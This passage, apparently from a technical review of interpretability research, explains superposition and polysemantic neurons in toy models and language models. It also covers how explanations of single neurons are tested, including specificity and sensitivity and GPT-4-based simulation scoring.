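Sparser features share dimensions over a wider range of importance. If a feature is active with probability p, and its values when active are uniformly distributed over a range centred on zero, k is 1.8/p. When features are active 20% of the time, those with an importance between λ/4 and λ share dimensions. When they are active 1% of the time, the range is from about λ/90 to λ. When they are active more than 60% of the time, k is below 3 and no features share dimensions. Each increase in capacity then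 helps a feature more than the last, so the best allocation gives whole dimensions to the most important features and nothing to the others.

Elhage and colleagues had measured the same quantity, which they called dimensionality, but the two models distribute it differently. In their model, features form small groups, each at right angles to the others, so with suitable axes each neuron would mix only a few features. In the squaring network, all the features that share dimensions belong to one large group, and every neuron mixes many of them whatever the axes. The theory therefore predicts when features will share dimensions more reliably than it predicts how many features each neuron will mix.

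A capacity below 1 also doesn't show why features overlap. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) distinguishes features that overlap only to save space, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, from features that share dimensions because they are related, such as the days of the week. The arrangement of related features may itself carry information, such as Monday's place between Sunday and Tuesday, and separating the features would lose that information.

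### Why the readout matters

Whether a layer has stored a feature depends on what operations later layers can use to read it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two on/off features stored in a single dimension. Each feature is active independently with probability p, and the stored value is h = f₁ − f₂.

A ReLU readout estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). If only the first feature is active, h is 1 and both estimates are right. If only the second is active, h is −1 and both are right again. The readout fails only when both are active, because they cancel and it reports that neither is there. This happens with probability p², so the readout explains a share

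1 − p/(1 − p)

of each feature's variance. That is 75% when features are active 20% of the time and 99% when they are active 1% of the time, and it approaches 100% as they become rarer.

A linear readout can only multiply h by a number and add a constant, so it can't remove the second feature's contribution. The best one for f₁ is p + h/2, which gives roughly a half when the first feature is active and roughly minus a half when the second one is. Each feature contributes half of the variance of h, so this readout explains exactly half of the variance of f₁, however sparse the features are.

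When a linear probe estimates a feature's strength poorly, the model may still represent the feature and be able to recover it in its next nonlinear step. A probe that only detects whether the feature is present is less affected. In the example, testing whether h is above zero identifies the first feature correctly except when both features are active.

The same difference appears with many features. Suppose k features out of a much larger number are active at a time. According to Shi and colleagues, for a single linear map to estimate every feature to a fixed accuracy, whichever k are active, the number of dimensions must grow roughly as k². For a method that searches for the smallest set of features that could have produced h, growth roughly in proportion to k is enough. A layer of neurons can't run such a search in one step, but it can do more than a linear map.

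*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proved how many active features the readout of the basic toy model, ReLU(Wᵀh + b), can identify when features are either on or off and their directions are well spread out. With n features in d dimensions, if the active features are chosen at random, the readout can almost always identify exactly which ones are active as long as there are at most on the order of d/log n of them. If it must work for every possible combination, the limit is on the order of √d.

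A layer that stores more features than it has dimensions can map different inputs to the same point, and no readout can then tell them apart. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this by storing red, green and blue as three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Dark red (one third of full red, no green or blue) lands on the same point as salmon (full red, two thirds each of green and blue). If at most two of the three colours can be present at once, each point represents only one mixture.

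### Computing with shared neurons

Storing features in few dimensions and recovering them later is a form of compression. An MLP layer also has to compute new features from the ones it receives. For example, it can combine "this token is 'security'" and "the previous token is 'social'" into "the phrase 'social security'".

Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to compute the absolute value of each feature. ReLU neurons can do this as ReLU(f) + ReLU(−f), which takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons could handle 20 features separately. The networks had 40 neurons and 100 features of decreasing importance. When features were active at least 30% of the time, every neuron was monosemantic. At 3%, a few neurons each represented many unimportant features, and at 0.1%, every neuron was highly polysemantic. At intermediate frequencies, many neurons had one main feature with a large weight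 and several others with smaller weights. Such a neuron would look monosemantic to someone who saw only its strongest activations.

In one network, two features share a neuron. Its input weights are 2 for the first feature and −½ for the second, and its output weights are ½ for the first output and 2 for the second. When the first feature is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, which correctly adds 1 to the first output but also wrongly adds 4 to the second. When the second feature is −1, the activation is ½, which correctly adds 1 to the second output and wrongly adds only ¼ to the first. Another neuron strongly suppresses the second output whenever the first feature would cause the larger error, and the final ReLU turns the resulting negative value into zero. So describing one of these neurons alone would not explain what either output does.

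Absolute value is still a simple computation because it never combines features. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes the computation as largely trivial in both this model and the one from Scherlis and colleagues. A harder test is the logical AND of two features, which is active only when both features are.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, designed a network that computes many ANDs with shared neurons. It assigns each AND a random set of neurons and sends both of its inputs to every neuron in the set. Each neuron has a bias of −1, so its activation is 1 when both inputs are active and 0 when only one is. The sets overlap, so other ANDs can activate some of the same neurons, but averaging over the whole set makes these errors small enough for later steps to remove. This version works when each input feeds only a few ANDs, and the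 full design uses other methods for inputs that feed many. They and Dan Alistarh later found the same technique in small networks trained in the ordinary way.

With at most two inputs active at a time, the full design computes M ANDs without error using on the order of √M · log M neurons. Adler and Shavit also proved that no design can do much better under certain conditions. Their argument applies to a network that must be able to compute any ordered list of M ANDs, with only its parameters determining which list. M different ANDs can be put in M! orders (M × (M − 1) × … × 1), and each order is a different task that needs its own parameters. Telling the orders apart takes about log₂(M!) bits, which grows as M log M and is about 18 million bits for a million ANDs.

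The limit on neurons follows from the limit on parameters. If the network consists of a fixed number of n × n matrices and each parameter has a fixed number of bits, then n neurons provide a number of bits proportional to n². The network therefore needs at least on the order of √(M log M) neurons to compute M features. Equivalently, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, though they can store exponentially many. The bound holds even if only two inputs are active at a time and the network makes errors on a fixed fraction, below half, of a specified set of inputs. If the order of the outputs doesn't matter, Adler and Shavit can prove only a weaker bound.

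Adler and Shavit's bound depends on the requirement that one network design must handle every list. Shi and colleagues describe a network designed by Hänni and colleagues in 2024 that computes the AND of every pair of d features. For a fixed number of active features, it needs only about √d neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors, although it has about d²/2 outputs. That is far below the bound, which doesn't apply here because the task is always the same and the parameters don't have to specify it. A trained language model also computes one particular function. The bound therefore limits how much a type of network can be made to do in general, but it doesn't give a maximum number of features for the MLP layers of GPT-2 Small.

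Such results also depend on what counts as success. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculated how many dimensions a stored vector needs if a separate unit reads off each pairwise AND. When the active features are few enough compared with the total, making the expected number of errors approach zero takes twice as many dimensions as making it almost certain that no errors occur. The gap arises because errors come in bursts. Many ANDs involve the same features, so one unlucky input can cause many wrong outputs, just as AB and CD together caused four. Under either standard, using the best threshold for the units instead of the midpoint cuts the required dimensions to a quarter.

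These constructions don't show that training will find a solution in which features share neurons. Shi and colleagues describe a series of experiments in which a network with 50 neurons had to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. In the first, from 2025, the network seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons, because it did better than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the others. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to an unintended mixing of the features in the task, and it disappeared when they removed the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a network on the clean task. Although the features were sparse, the network handled only half of them when trained with the usual squared error. When they instead used the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it handled all 100. Each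 feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features.

### From toy models to MLP neurons

If an MLP layer represents more features than it has neurons, and each feature is a direction in the space of activations, then some neurons must respond to more than one feature. The toy models show that ordinary training can produce this arrangement when features are sparse and the loss rewards representing them. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI have reproduced several of the basic results.

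Researchers infer that the MLP layers of language models represent more features than they have neurons, and that this is why so many of their neurons are polysemantic. This fits the observation that real layers contain both clean and mixed neurons, as the toy networks do at intermediate sparsity. Elhage and colleagues also note that neurons in the first MLP layer are often extremely polysemantic. They suggest that this layer distinguishes between meanings of the same token, such as "die" in English and in German, and such features would be very sparse. The three Pythia neurons that jointly identify "social security" are more direct evidence, because they show a real layer using a code much like the pair code.

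Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real layer, so nobody can check by counting whether they outnumber its neurons. The features in the toy models are also mostly independent, and the loss rewards reproducing or transforming each one, whereas a language model's loss rewards only predicting the next token well. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons to carry over to real models, but are much less sure that the geometry will.

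Polysemantic neurons alone don't show that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Two features can have directions at right angles to each other, with each direction halfway between the axes of two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though the layer has a dimension for each. Neurons can also become polysemantic during training even when the layer has enough of them for every feature. Shi and colleagues conclude that no one has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition and how much from these other causes.

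## Can a neuron be polysemantic without superposition?

Researchers observe polysemanticity in a neuron's responses, while superposition is a claim about how a whole layer stores its features. Shi and colleagues separate the two by defining superposition without mentioning neurons. Under their definition, a set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with another's and a single readout can recover all of them to a chosen accuracy. A few features can meet this definition even in a layer with more dimensions than features, so they use a separate measure, the number of recoverable features per dimension, to show whether features outnumber dimensions.

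### Directions that don't line up with the neurons

Two neurons can look polysemantic when they represent two features whose directions are at right angles but don't line up with the neuron axes, such as (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). A later layer can recover both features exactly by rotating these directions back onto the neuron axes, so nothing has been compressed.

The negative number makes this harder to apply to a real MLP layer, because a ReLU neuron can't go below zero. A feature can lower the neuron's activation only if something else has raised it. If features only ever raise activations, every neuron they share adds a positive amount to the dot product of their directions, so two features at right angles can't share any neurons. Rotation alone therefore can't explain a neuron that is usually inactive and fires on several unrelated features, unless some other neuron's activation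 rises for one of those features and falls for another.

However, directions don't have to be at right angles to avoid compression. If one feature has direction (1, 1) and the other (1, 0), the first neuron fires for both features and looks polysemantic. Even when both features are active, a later layer can read the (1, 1) feature from the second neuron, and the (1, 0) feature from the first neuron's activation minus the second's.

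The nonlinear function gives training a reason to line features up with neurons, but only a weak one for features that rarely occur together. Some computations also require mixing. Two neurons that square their inputs can multiply two numbers:

xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)²

One neuron receives x + y and the other x − y, so both respond to both x and y. If each neuron responded to only one of the two numbers, no weighted sum of their outputs could equal the product xy. A researcher who varied x and y separately would probably call both neurons polysemantic, though there are only two inputs and two neurons.

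### When mixing lowers the training loss

Features can also share a neuron because sharing improves the model's predictions, even if no later layer can tell the features apart. Bricken and colleagues illustrate this with a single neuron that is either on or off. Every input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature is always followed by its own token. The model makes one prediction when the neuron is on and another when it is off.

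Language models train on cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and has no loss on those inputs. On the other three quarters of inputs, it has to spread its prediction evenly over three tokens, for a loss of ln 3. The average is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. A polysemantic neuron that fires on both A and B gives a lower average loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, because the model then splits its prediction between only two tokens on every input.

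This is because the neuron's state carries the most information when the neuron is on half the time. With 100 equally common features instead of four, a neuron that fired on 50 of them would give the lowest loss.

A single neuron that fires on two features loses the information about which one was present, so this isn't superposition. With two such neurons, each still firing on two features, the model could identify all four features from the four combinations of on and off. To rule out such combinations, Bricken and colleagues trained models with one-hot activations, where only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but individual neurons were still polysemantic. They concluded that changes to the architecture can't make a language model fully monosemantic.

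The argument depends on the loss. Suppose we instead add up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, which is 1 for the right token and 0 for the others:

| The neuron fires on | Cross-entropy loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| A | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Under squared error, mixing equally common features has no advantage. If A is even slightly more common than the other three, the neuron that fires only on A has the lower squared error. Under cross-entropy, the mixed neuron remains better until A makes up 40% of inputs. The example suggests that common features are more likely to get their own neurons, though features in language are usually much rarer than 40% of inputs.

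The example also has far fewer neurons than features. With a neuron for every feature, a one-hot model would not need to mix features. This may be part of why neurons were easier to describe in Korznikov and colleagues' sparse TinyStories model, which has thousands per layer. Sparse activations can evidently reduce mixing a great deal without eliminating it.

### Features that collide by chance

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that features can also end up sharing a neuron by accident, even when there are more neurons than features. They call this incidental polysemanticity. A preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism using a small network similar to the basic toy model of superposition.

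The network has n features and m neurons, with m at least as large as n, and every input contains a single feature. Feature i has a vector Wᵢ of weights, one for each neuron, which starts out random. When feature i is present, the network's estimate of feature j is ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ). Training reduces the sum over all features of

(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁

where j runs over the other features, ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of the vector and ‖Wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. The squared bracket is smallest when the network reproduces the feature correctly. The sum over j penalizes false readings of other features, and the term with λ penalizes activity in the neurons.

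If we ignore false readings and constant factors, training increases a weight of size w at the rate (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)w and reduces it at the constant rate λ. Weights larger than λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink to zero. As the vector's length approaches 1, this threshold rises and larger and larger weights shrink to zero, until a single neuron represents the feature. This is most likely to be the neuron that had the largest weight at the start.

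Two features have their largest starting weights on the same neuron with probability 1/m. If the two weights have the same sign, each feature causes false readings of the other, and training quickly shrinks at least one of the weights. If the signs are opposite, the dot product is negative and the ReLU removes the false reading. Training then doesn't separate the features, so the neuron ends up with a positive weight for one and a negative weight for the other.

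There are about n²/2 pairs of features, and half of all collisions involve opposite signs, so we should expect about n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons. With 256 features, that is 64 if the network has 256 neurons, and still 4 if it has 4,096, or 16 for each feature. The team trained networks across this range and found the formula fairly accurate. The network would need more than 16,384 neurons for the expected number to fall below one.

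A reader of the preliminary report objected that features never occur together in the training data. If they often did, the reader predicted, polysemanticity would fall substantially, perhaps to zero. Two features on a shared neuron cancel when both are active, so training would then tend to separate them. The team replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that the effect was worth measuring.

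The mechanism also doesn't transfer directly to MLP layers, because the hidden neurons in this network can have negative activations and ReLU neurons can't. Lecomte and colleagues suggest that two features could share a neuron harmlessly for other reasons, for example if the context shows which one is present. The penalty on activity is uncommon in practice, though they found that noise in the neurons can also produce incidental polysemanticity.

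### Layers with neurons to spare

A layer with many spare neurons can also develop neurons that specialise. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, trained networks with a single layer of 4,096 neurons to predict a number from artificial data. The inputs came from 25 or 50 separate clusters. In each cluster, the correct answer depended on a different direction in the input, and the network was not given the cluster labels.

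A neuron counted as specialised if its weights pointed almost entirely along one cluster's own directions, which are the cluster's centre and the direction that determines the answer. A specialised neuron counted as monosemantic if more than half of its total squared activation came from that cluster. The table gives both groups as shares of the active neurons, the smallest set that accounted for 99.9% of the neurons' total importance. ReGLU and SwiGLU neurons have a gate, as Llama's neurons do.

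| Type of neuron | 25 clusters: specialised | 25 clusters: specialised and monosemantic | 50 clusters: specialised | 50 clusters: specialised and monosemantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16% | 10% | 22% | 22% |
| GELU | 78% | 36% | 75% | 49% |
| ReGLU | 44% | 42% | 75% | 75% |
| SwiGLU | 58% | 41% | 40% | 27% |

Almost none of the neurons would have counted as specialised if their weights had pointed in random directions. But specialised neurons often fired on other clusters. With 25 clusters, the ReLU network had about 155 active neurons per cluster, yet a third of its specialised neurons got at least half of their activation from other clusters. The direction that determines the answer in one cluster is irrelevant in the others, but inputs there still vary along it. A neuron that follows this direction therefore fires in other clusters unless its remaining weights prevent it.

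Abedsoltan and colleagues also proved that in an idealised version of the task, with very small starting weights, every neuron's weights turn towards a single cluster early in training. The neuron's random starting direction determines which cluster. Several neurons may therefore turn towards the same cluster, but none turns towards two. This differs from the network that Lecomte and colleagues studied, where each feature ends up on one neuron and two features can end up on the same one.

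These conditions favour clean neurons much more than those in a language model do. There are at least 80 neurons for every cluster, each input belongs to only one cluster, and the clusters are well separated. The networks also train on squared error, which doesn't reward mixing in the way cross-entropy does in the four-feature example. The results show that ordinary training can produce specialised neurons, but not how many to expect in GPT-2 Small.

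### Neurons that respond to a word in all its senses

Some neurons may only look polysemantic because of how researchers count features. A neuron that fires on "bank" in texts about money and texts about rivers appears to combine two concepts, but it may simply detect the word. The "school" neurons in the OPT models are detectors of this kind. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) measured how much of the overlap in neurons' responses comes from shared words rather than shared meanings.

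They took 407 nouns and verbs with at least two unrelated senses from a collection of sentences in which people had labelled the sense of each word. They then compared the MLP activations at the target words in four kinds of sentence pair:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" for a lender in both | "bank" for a lender and for a riverside |
| **Different word** | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

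They tested nine models with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters: two sizes of GPT-2, BERT, ELECTRA, three sizes of Pythia and two of Llama 2. In all of them, the same word with different meanings produced more similar activations than different words with the same meaning. In the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 for the first kind of pair and 0.076 for the second.

To compare layers, they divided the difference between these two similarities by the difference in similarity between pairs that share both word and meaning (the most similar) and pairs that share neither (the least similar). The result is 1 if only the word matters and 0 if word and meaning matter equally. It fell from 0.74 in GPT-2 Small's first layer to 0.29 in its last. The effects of word and meaning are roughly additive, so the word accounts for about 87% of their combined effect in the first layer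 and about 65% in the last.

Much of this comes from the input. The same calculation on GPT-2 Small's token embeddings, before any layer has processed them, gives 0.71. The first MLP layer is only slightly above that, and every later layer is below 0.71. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the effect isn't merely inherited from the embeddings, but these numbers only weakly support that.

Without using the sense labels, they also looked for neurons that fire reliably on one word and much less on others. In GPT-2 Small, 67.3% of these word detectors responded almost equally to both senses of the word, and only 0.1% clearly distinguished them. Ablating neurons that distinguished senses reduced the model's accuracy at identifying the right sense by 8 percentage points, from an average of 73%, while ablating neurons that didn't reduced it by less than one point.

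When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for word detectors, 6.5% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in one middle layer of GPT-2 Small lost that label. The average across layers was 10.4%, which they consider conservative because they corrected only for the 50 strongest detectors of each word. Even so, about 90% of the flagged neurons kept the label. They also report, only for test sentences built around words with several meanings, that two inputs activating the same flagged neuron shared a word about 57% of the time. Shared words can't explain a neuron that fires on both Korean text and HTTP requests.

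### Telling the causes apart in a real model

The different causes should leave different evidence in a trained model:

| Cause | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| Superposition | Later layers can recover more features than the layer has neurons |
| Directions off the neuron axes | A different set of axes, no more numerous than the neurons, gives each feature its own coordinate |
| Cross-entropy loss | No combination of neurons distinguishes the features that share a neuron |
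| Chance | Features share a neuron although others are free, and the pairings change when training starts from different random weights |
| Word form | The apparently unrelated inputs contain the same word |

The three Pythia neurons jointly identify "social security", so the model keeps the information that would be lost in the four-feature example. Each neuron also fires on phrases that contain neither word, so none of them is a detector for either word. But we can't conclude that features outnumber neurons without knowing how many phrases the layer represents.

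Retraining the same model with wider MLP layers could help show whether a shortage of neurons causes the mixing. If it does, the mixing should disappear once every feature can have its own neuron. In the network with chance collisions, doubling the number of neurons only halves the number of polysemantic ones. However, a wider language model may also learn more features, which could use up the extra neurons.

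Another experiment would be to duplicate a single polysemantic neuron, halve the output weights of both copies so that the model's predictions stay the same, add a little noise to their input weights and continue training. Each copy might then take over one of the features. *Incidental polysemanticity* proposes this as a way to remove incidental polysemanticity, but a successful split wouldn't show that the polysemanticity had been incidental, because a layer that was short of neurons would also benefit from the extra one. Finding unused neurons in the layer wouldn't show this either. A ReLU neuron that never fires gets no gradient from the loss, so training may be unable to use it even when other neurons are overloaded.

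Researchers can check for shared words from the text, but all the other tests require a list of the layer's features, which they don't have, so no one has measured how much each cause contributes. *Incidental polysemanticity* also leaves open whether a trained model's weights would be enough to identify the cause, or whether researchers would need a record of how the neuron developed during training.

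## How is an explanation of a single neuron tested?

### Reading the strongest activations

The simplest way to explain a neuron is to collect the passages that activate it most strongly and look for something they have in common. By itself, this method tests the explanation only on the passages it was based on.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that explaining a neuron from the sentences that most strongly activate it can be badly misleading, because the pattern can change with the dataset. BERT is a language model from Google that represents each sentence as a vector of 768 numbers. The team studied the coordinates of this vector, not MLP neurons, but the method is the same. In questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated coordinate 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia text, they began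 with a date and described an event. In novels, they described people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of the sentences that most strongly activated a coordinate, but in only 4 of 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. They also both found one in 27 of 33 sets of the sentences furthest along a random direction, so a clear pattern is little evidence that a coordinate means anything in particular. The team attributes this result to BERT giving similar sentences similar vectors, which means the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Each text collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the pattern changes with the collection. The team recommends testing every explanation on several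 collections.

Looking only at strong activations can also hide a neuron's weaker responses, as with the neurons in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks that had one main feature and several weaker ones. Suppose a neuron's activation is twice the strength of feature A when A is present, and half the strength of feature B when B is present. Suppose also that the two features are equally common, never occur together and have strengths between 0 and 1. Every activation above 0.5 then comes from A, so a list of the strongest examples would include only examples of A. But B causes half of the neuron's activations, and examples from the whole activation range would reveal this.

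### Specificity and sensitivity

An explanation can fail in two ways, and each needs its own test. Specificity is the share of the neuron's activations that occur when the feature named in the explanation is present. Sensitivity is the share of the feature's appearances that make the neuron fire. Papers that treat the explanation as a prediction of the neuron's activity usually call specificity "recall" and sensitivity "precision".

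Suppose a neuron is either on or off and fires on 300 of 10,000 random tokens, including 90 of the 100 Korean tokens in the sample. The explanation "Korean text" has a sensitivity of 90%, but its specificity is only 30%, because 210 of the 300 activations are on other tokens. The explanation "anything except ordinary English prose" covers 2,000 tokens, including 290 of the 300 that activate the neuron, so its specificity is 97% but its sensitivity is under 15%.

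An explanation of a polysemantic neuron is typically too narrow, because it covers only one of the things the neuron responds to. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, point out that asking people whether an explanation fits the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly measures only specificity. Such a test can't detect an explanation that is too broad. If a neuron fires only on pets, "animals" fits every example as well as "pets" does.

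One study checked 18 ways of scoring explanations by spoiling correct ones. One test deleted half of the labels marking where the feature was present, which makes an explanation too narrow, and the other added an equal number of false labels, which makes it too broad. A useful score should fall in both tests. Specificity never fell when labels were added, and sensitivity fell for fewer than half of the neurons when labels were deleted. Plain accuracy also did badly, because most neurons are inactive on most inputs. For a neuron active on 3% of inputs, the explanation "never fires" would be right 97% of the time.

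Five scores passed both tests, including the F1 score and the correlation between the neuron's activations and the presence of the feature. The F1 score combines specificity and sensitivity into a single number that is high only if both are high.

### Predicting activations from an explanation

Labelling features by hand is too slow for thousands of neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated both the writing and the testing of explanations for GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. For each neuron, the procedure was:

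1. Run GPT-2 XL on many short excerpts of text and record the neuron's activation at every token.
2. Show GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, with the activation of each token, and ask for a short explanation.
3. Give GPT-4 the explanation and ten other excerpts without their activations, and have it predict the activation at every token on a scale from 0 to 10. In this role it is called the simulator.
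4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

With aₜ for the real activation at token t, pₜ for the predicted one, and bars for averages over all tokens in the ten excerpts, the explanation score is

r = Σₜ (aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √( Σₜ (aₜ − ā)² · Σₜ (pₜ − p̄)² )

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. Doubling every prediction doesn't change the score, so only relative strengths matter. Unlike specificity and sensitivity, the score doesn't require a threshold for deciding when a neuron is on.

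The score depends on the simulator as well as the explanation. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) warns that using the same model as explainer and simulator may inflate the score. In its example, an explainer's misunderstanding of a concept would not lower the score if the simulator misunderstood the concept in the same way. For features learned by sparse autoencoders, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that choices in the scoring procedure caused most of the variation in scores.

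A high score also doesn't show that the model has learned anything. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that features found in transformers with random weights can score about as well as those from trained ones. Even a random network can respond to patterns already present in text in ways that are easy to describe.

### How the test texts change the score

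A neuron may fire so rarely that ten random excerpts would contain no activations. Bills and colleagues therefore tested each explanation on five excerpts that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. This allows a test to use fewer excerpts, but it changes what the score measures.

Suppose the excerpts that activate the neuron in the invented example most strongly are all in Korean, and the neuron fires on 90% of their tokens. The table compares the score on random text with the score on text where half of the tokens come from these excerpts.

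| Explanation | Specificity | Sensitivity | Score on random text | Score on top and random text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Korean text" | 30% | 90% | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| "Anything except ordinary English prose" | 97% | 15% | 0.34 | 0.76 |

Both explanations are as wrong as before, but their scores are now much higher. The narrow one's score rises because the neuron's other activations appear only in the random half, where they are rare, and the broad one's rises because most of the text that fits it without activating the neuron is missing. In tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, false labels lowered the correlation for nearly every neuron on uniformly sampled inputs, but for only 60% on a mixture of top and random inputs.

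Part of the score can also come from distinguishing strongly activating excerpts from random ones, without knowing which tokens activate the neuron. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons, for which GPT-4's predictions scored 0.160 on average. Chen ignored the explanations, predicted 1 for every token in the five top excerpts and 0 for every other token, and scored 0.227. This rule relies on the order of the excerpts, which GPT-4 had not seen, so GPT-4 could not have used it.

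The explanations still carried some information. When Chen used a newer commercial model as the simulator, the average score was 0.197 with the correct explanations and 0.017 after shuffling them among the neurons. Chen recommends reporting every score next to the best score possible without the explanation. Separate scores for the top and random excerpts, as in *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, also help show where a high score comes from.

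### Testing high-scoring explanations on new sentences

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the best of these explanations more directly, using a random sample of 300 with scores of at least 0.8. To measure sensitivity, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and put each one in a sentence, then checked whether the neuron fired. To measure specificity, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the text fitted the explanation.

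Sensitivity averaged 64%, specificity 50%, and the F1 score 0.56. Randomly pairing neurons with explanations gave an F1 score of zero. One neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, supposedly for four-digit years, fired on "1959" but not on "2003".

Huang and colleagues show how a wrong explanation can get a high score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The explanation's sensitivity is 50% if the test sentences contain the two years equally often. But if one excerpt in a hundred contains "2001", there is only about a 5% chance that any of the five random excerpts does, so the explanation will usually get a perfect score.

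The test was strict in counting any activation above zero as firing. GPT-4 had written the explanations from the strongest activations, so weak activations on other text counted against explanations that were not meant to cover them. This could explain some of the low specificity, but not why the neuron did not fire on "Thursday".

Some explanations were also too vague to test properly. For example, it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza. More than 30% of the explanations for GPT-2 XL contained the phrase "related to".

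### Swapping activations

A neuron may fire on exactly the text its explanation describes and still not affect the model's predictions, so Huang and colleagues also ran a causal test. In one of their illustrations, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with one neuron's activation replaced by its activation for "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron's activation determines which year the rest of the model uses, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

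The researchers used tasks that involved numbers, verb tenses and the capitals of countries. Within each layer, they ranked neurons by the score of an explanation that mentioned the relevant concept, then swapped the activations of the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on. For comparison, they also swapped the activations of random neurons, and of the neurons whose activations best distinguished the relevant tokens from others in the test sentences.

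On most tasks, choosing neurons by their explanations worked no better than choosing them at random. Choosing them by explanations about numbers worked somewhat better than chance, but far worse than choosing them by their activations. In the first layer, swapping the 20% of neurons chosen by their activations produced about 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. The team found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer in the expected way.

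These results are strong evidence against using the explanations to decide which neurons to edit, but weaker evidence that the explanations misdescribe the inputs. A neuron that fired equally on every year would fit the explanation "years" perfectly, but swapping its activation between two years would change nothing. The explanations also cover only what makes a neuron fire, not what its firing does. As OpenAI acknowledged when it released them, a neuron that fires on full stops could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences.

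Single neurons can have measurable causal effects when researchers choose them for their outputs, as the " an" neuron in GPT-2 Large shows.

### Several explanations for one neuron

If a neuron responds to several things, a single explanation will be either too narrow or too vague. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each neuron a list of explanations. GPT-4o writes broad descriptions of the passages that strongly activate the neuron, then splits them into single conditions, such as "fires on the symbol # in code comments". A clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar meanings and keeps one from each group.

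The last step refines each explanation. GPT-4o receives the earlier versions with their scores and generates eight new ones, and a simulator scores them on text not used to write them. The process repeats up to five times. Liu and colleagues applied the method to the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

| Model | Explanations per neuron | Score before refinement | Score after refinement |
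|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

Refinement raised the average score by about 0.05 to 0.10 in each of the four layers. But the version without refinement had already split the explanations, so these gains don't show that several explanations predict a neuron better than one. Liu and colleagues compare their lists with single explanations from an earlier method only through examples.

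The number of explanations also does not reliably show how many things a neuron responds to, because the algorithm groups descriptions rather than activations. One Llama neuron has three explanations: the token "Rolla" (a city in Missouri), towns known for an institution or event, and any populated place in the world. The third includes the second, and both probably include most uses of the first. The method can also lose a meaning. The first descriptions of another neuron included words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", but none of its six final explanations mentions calculation.

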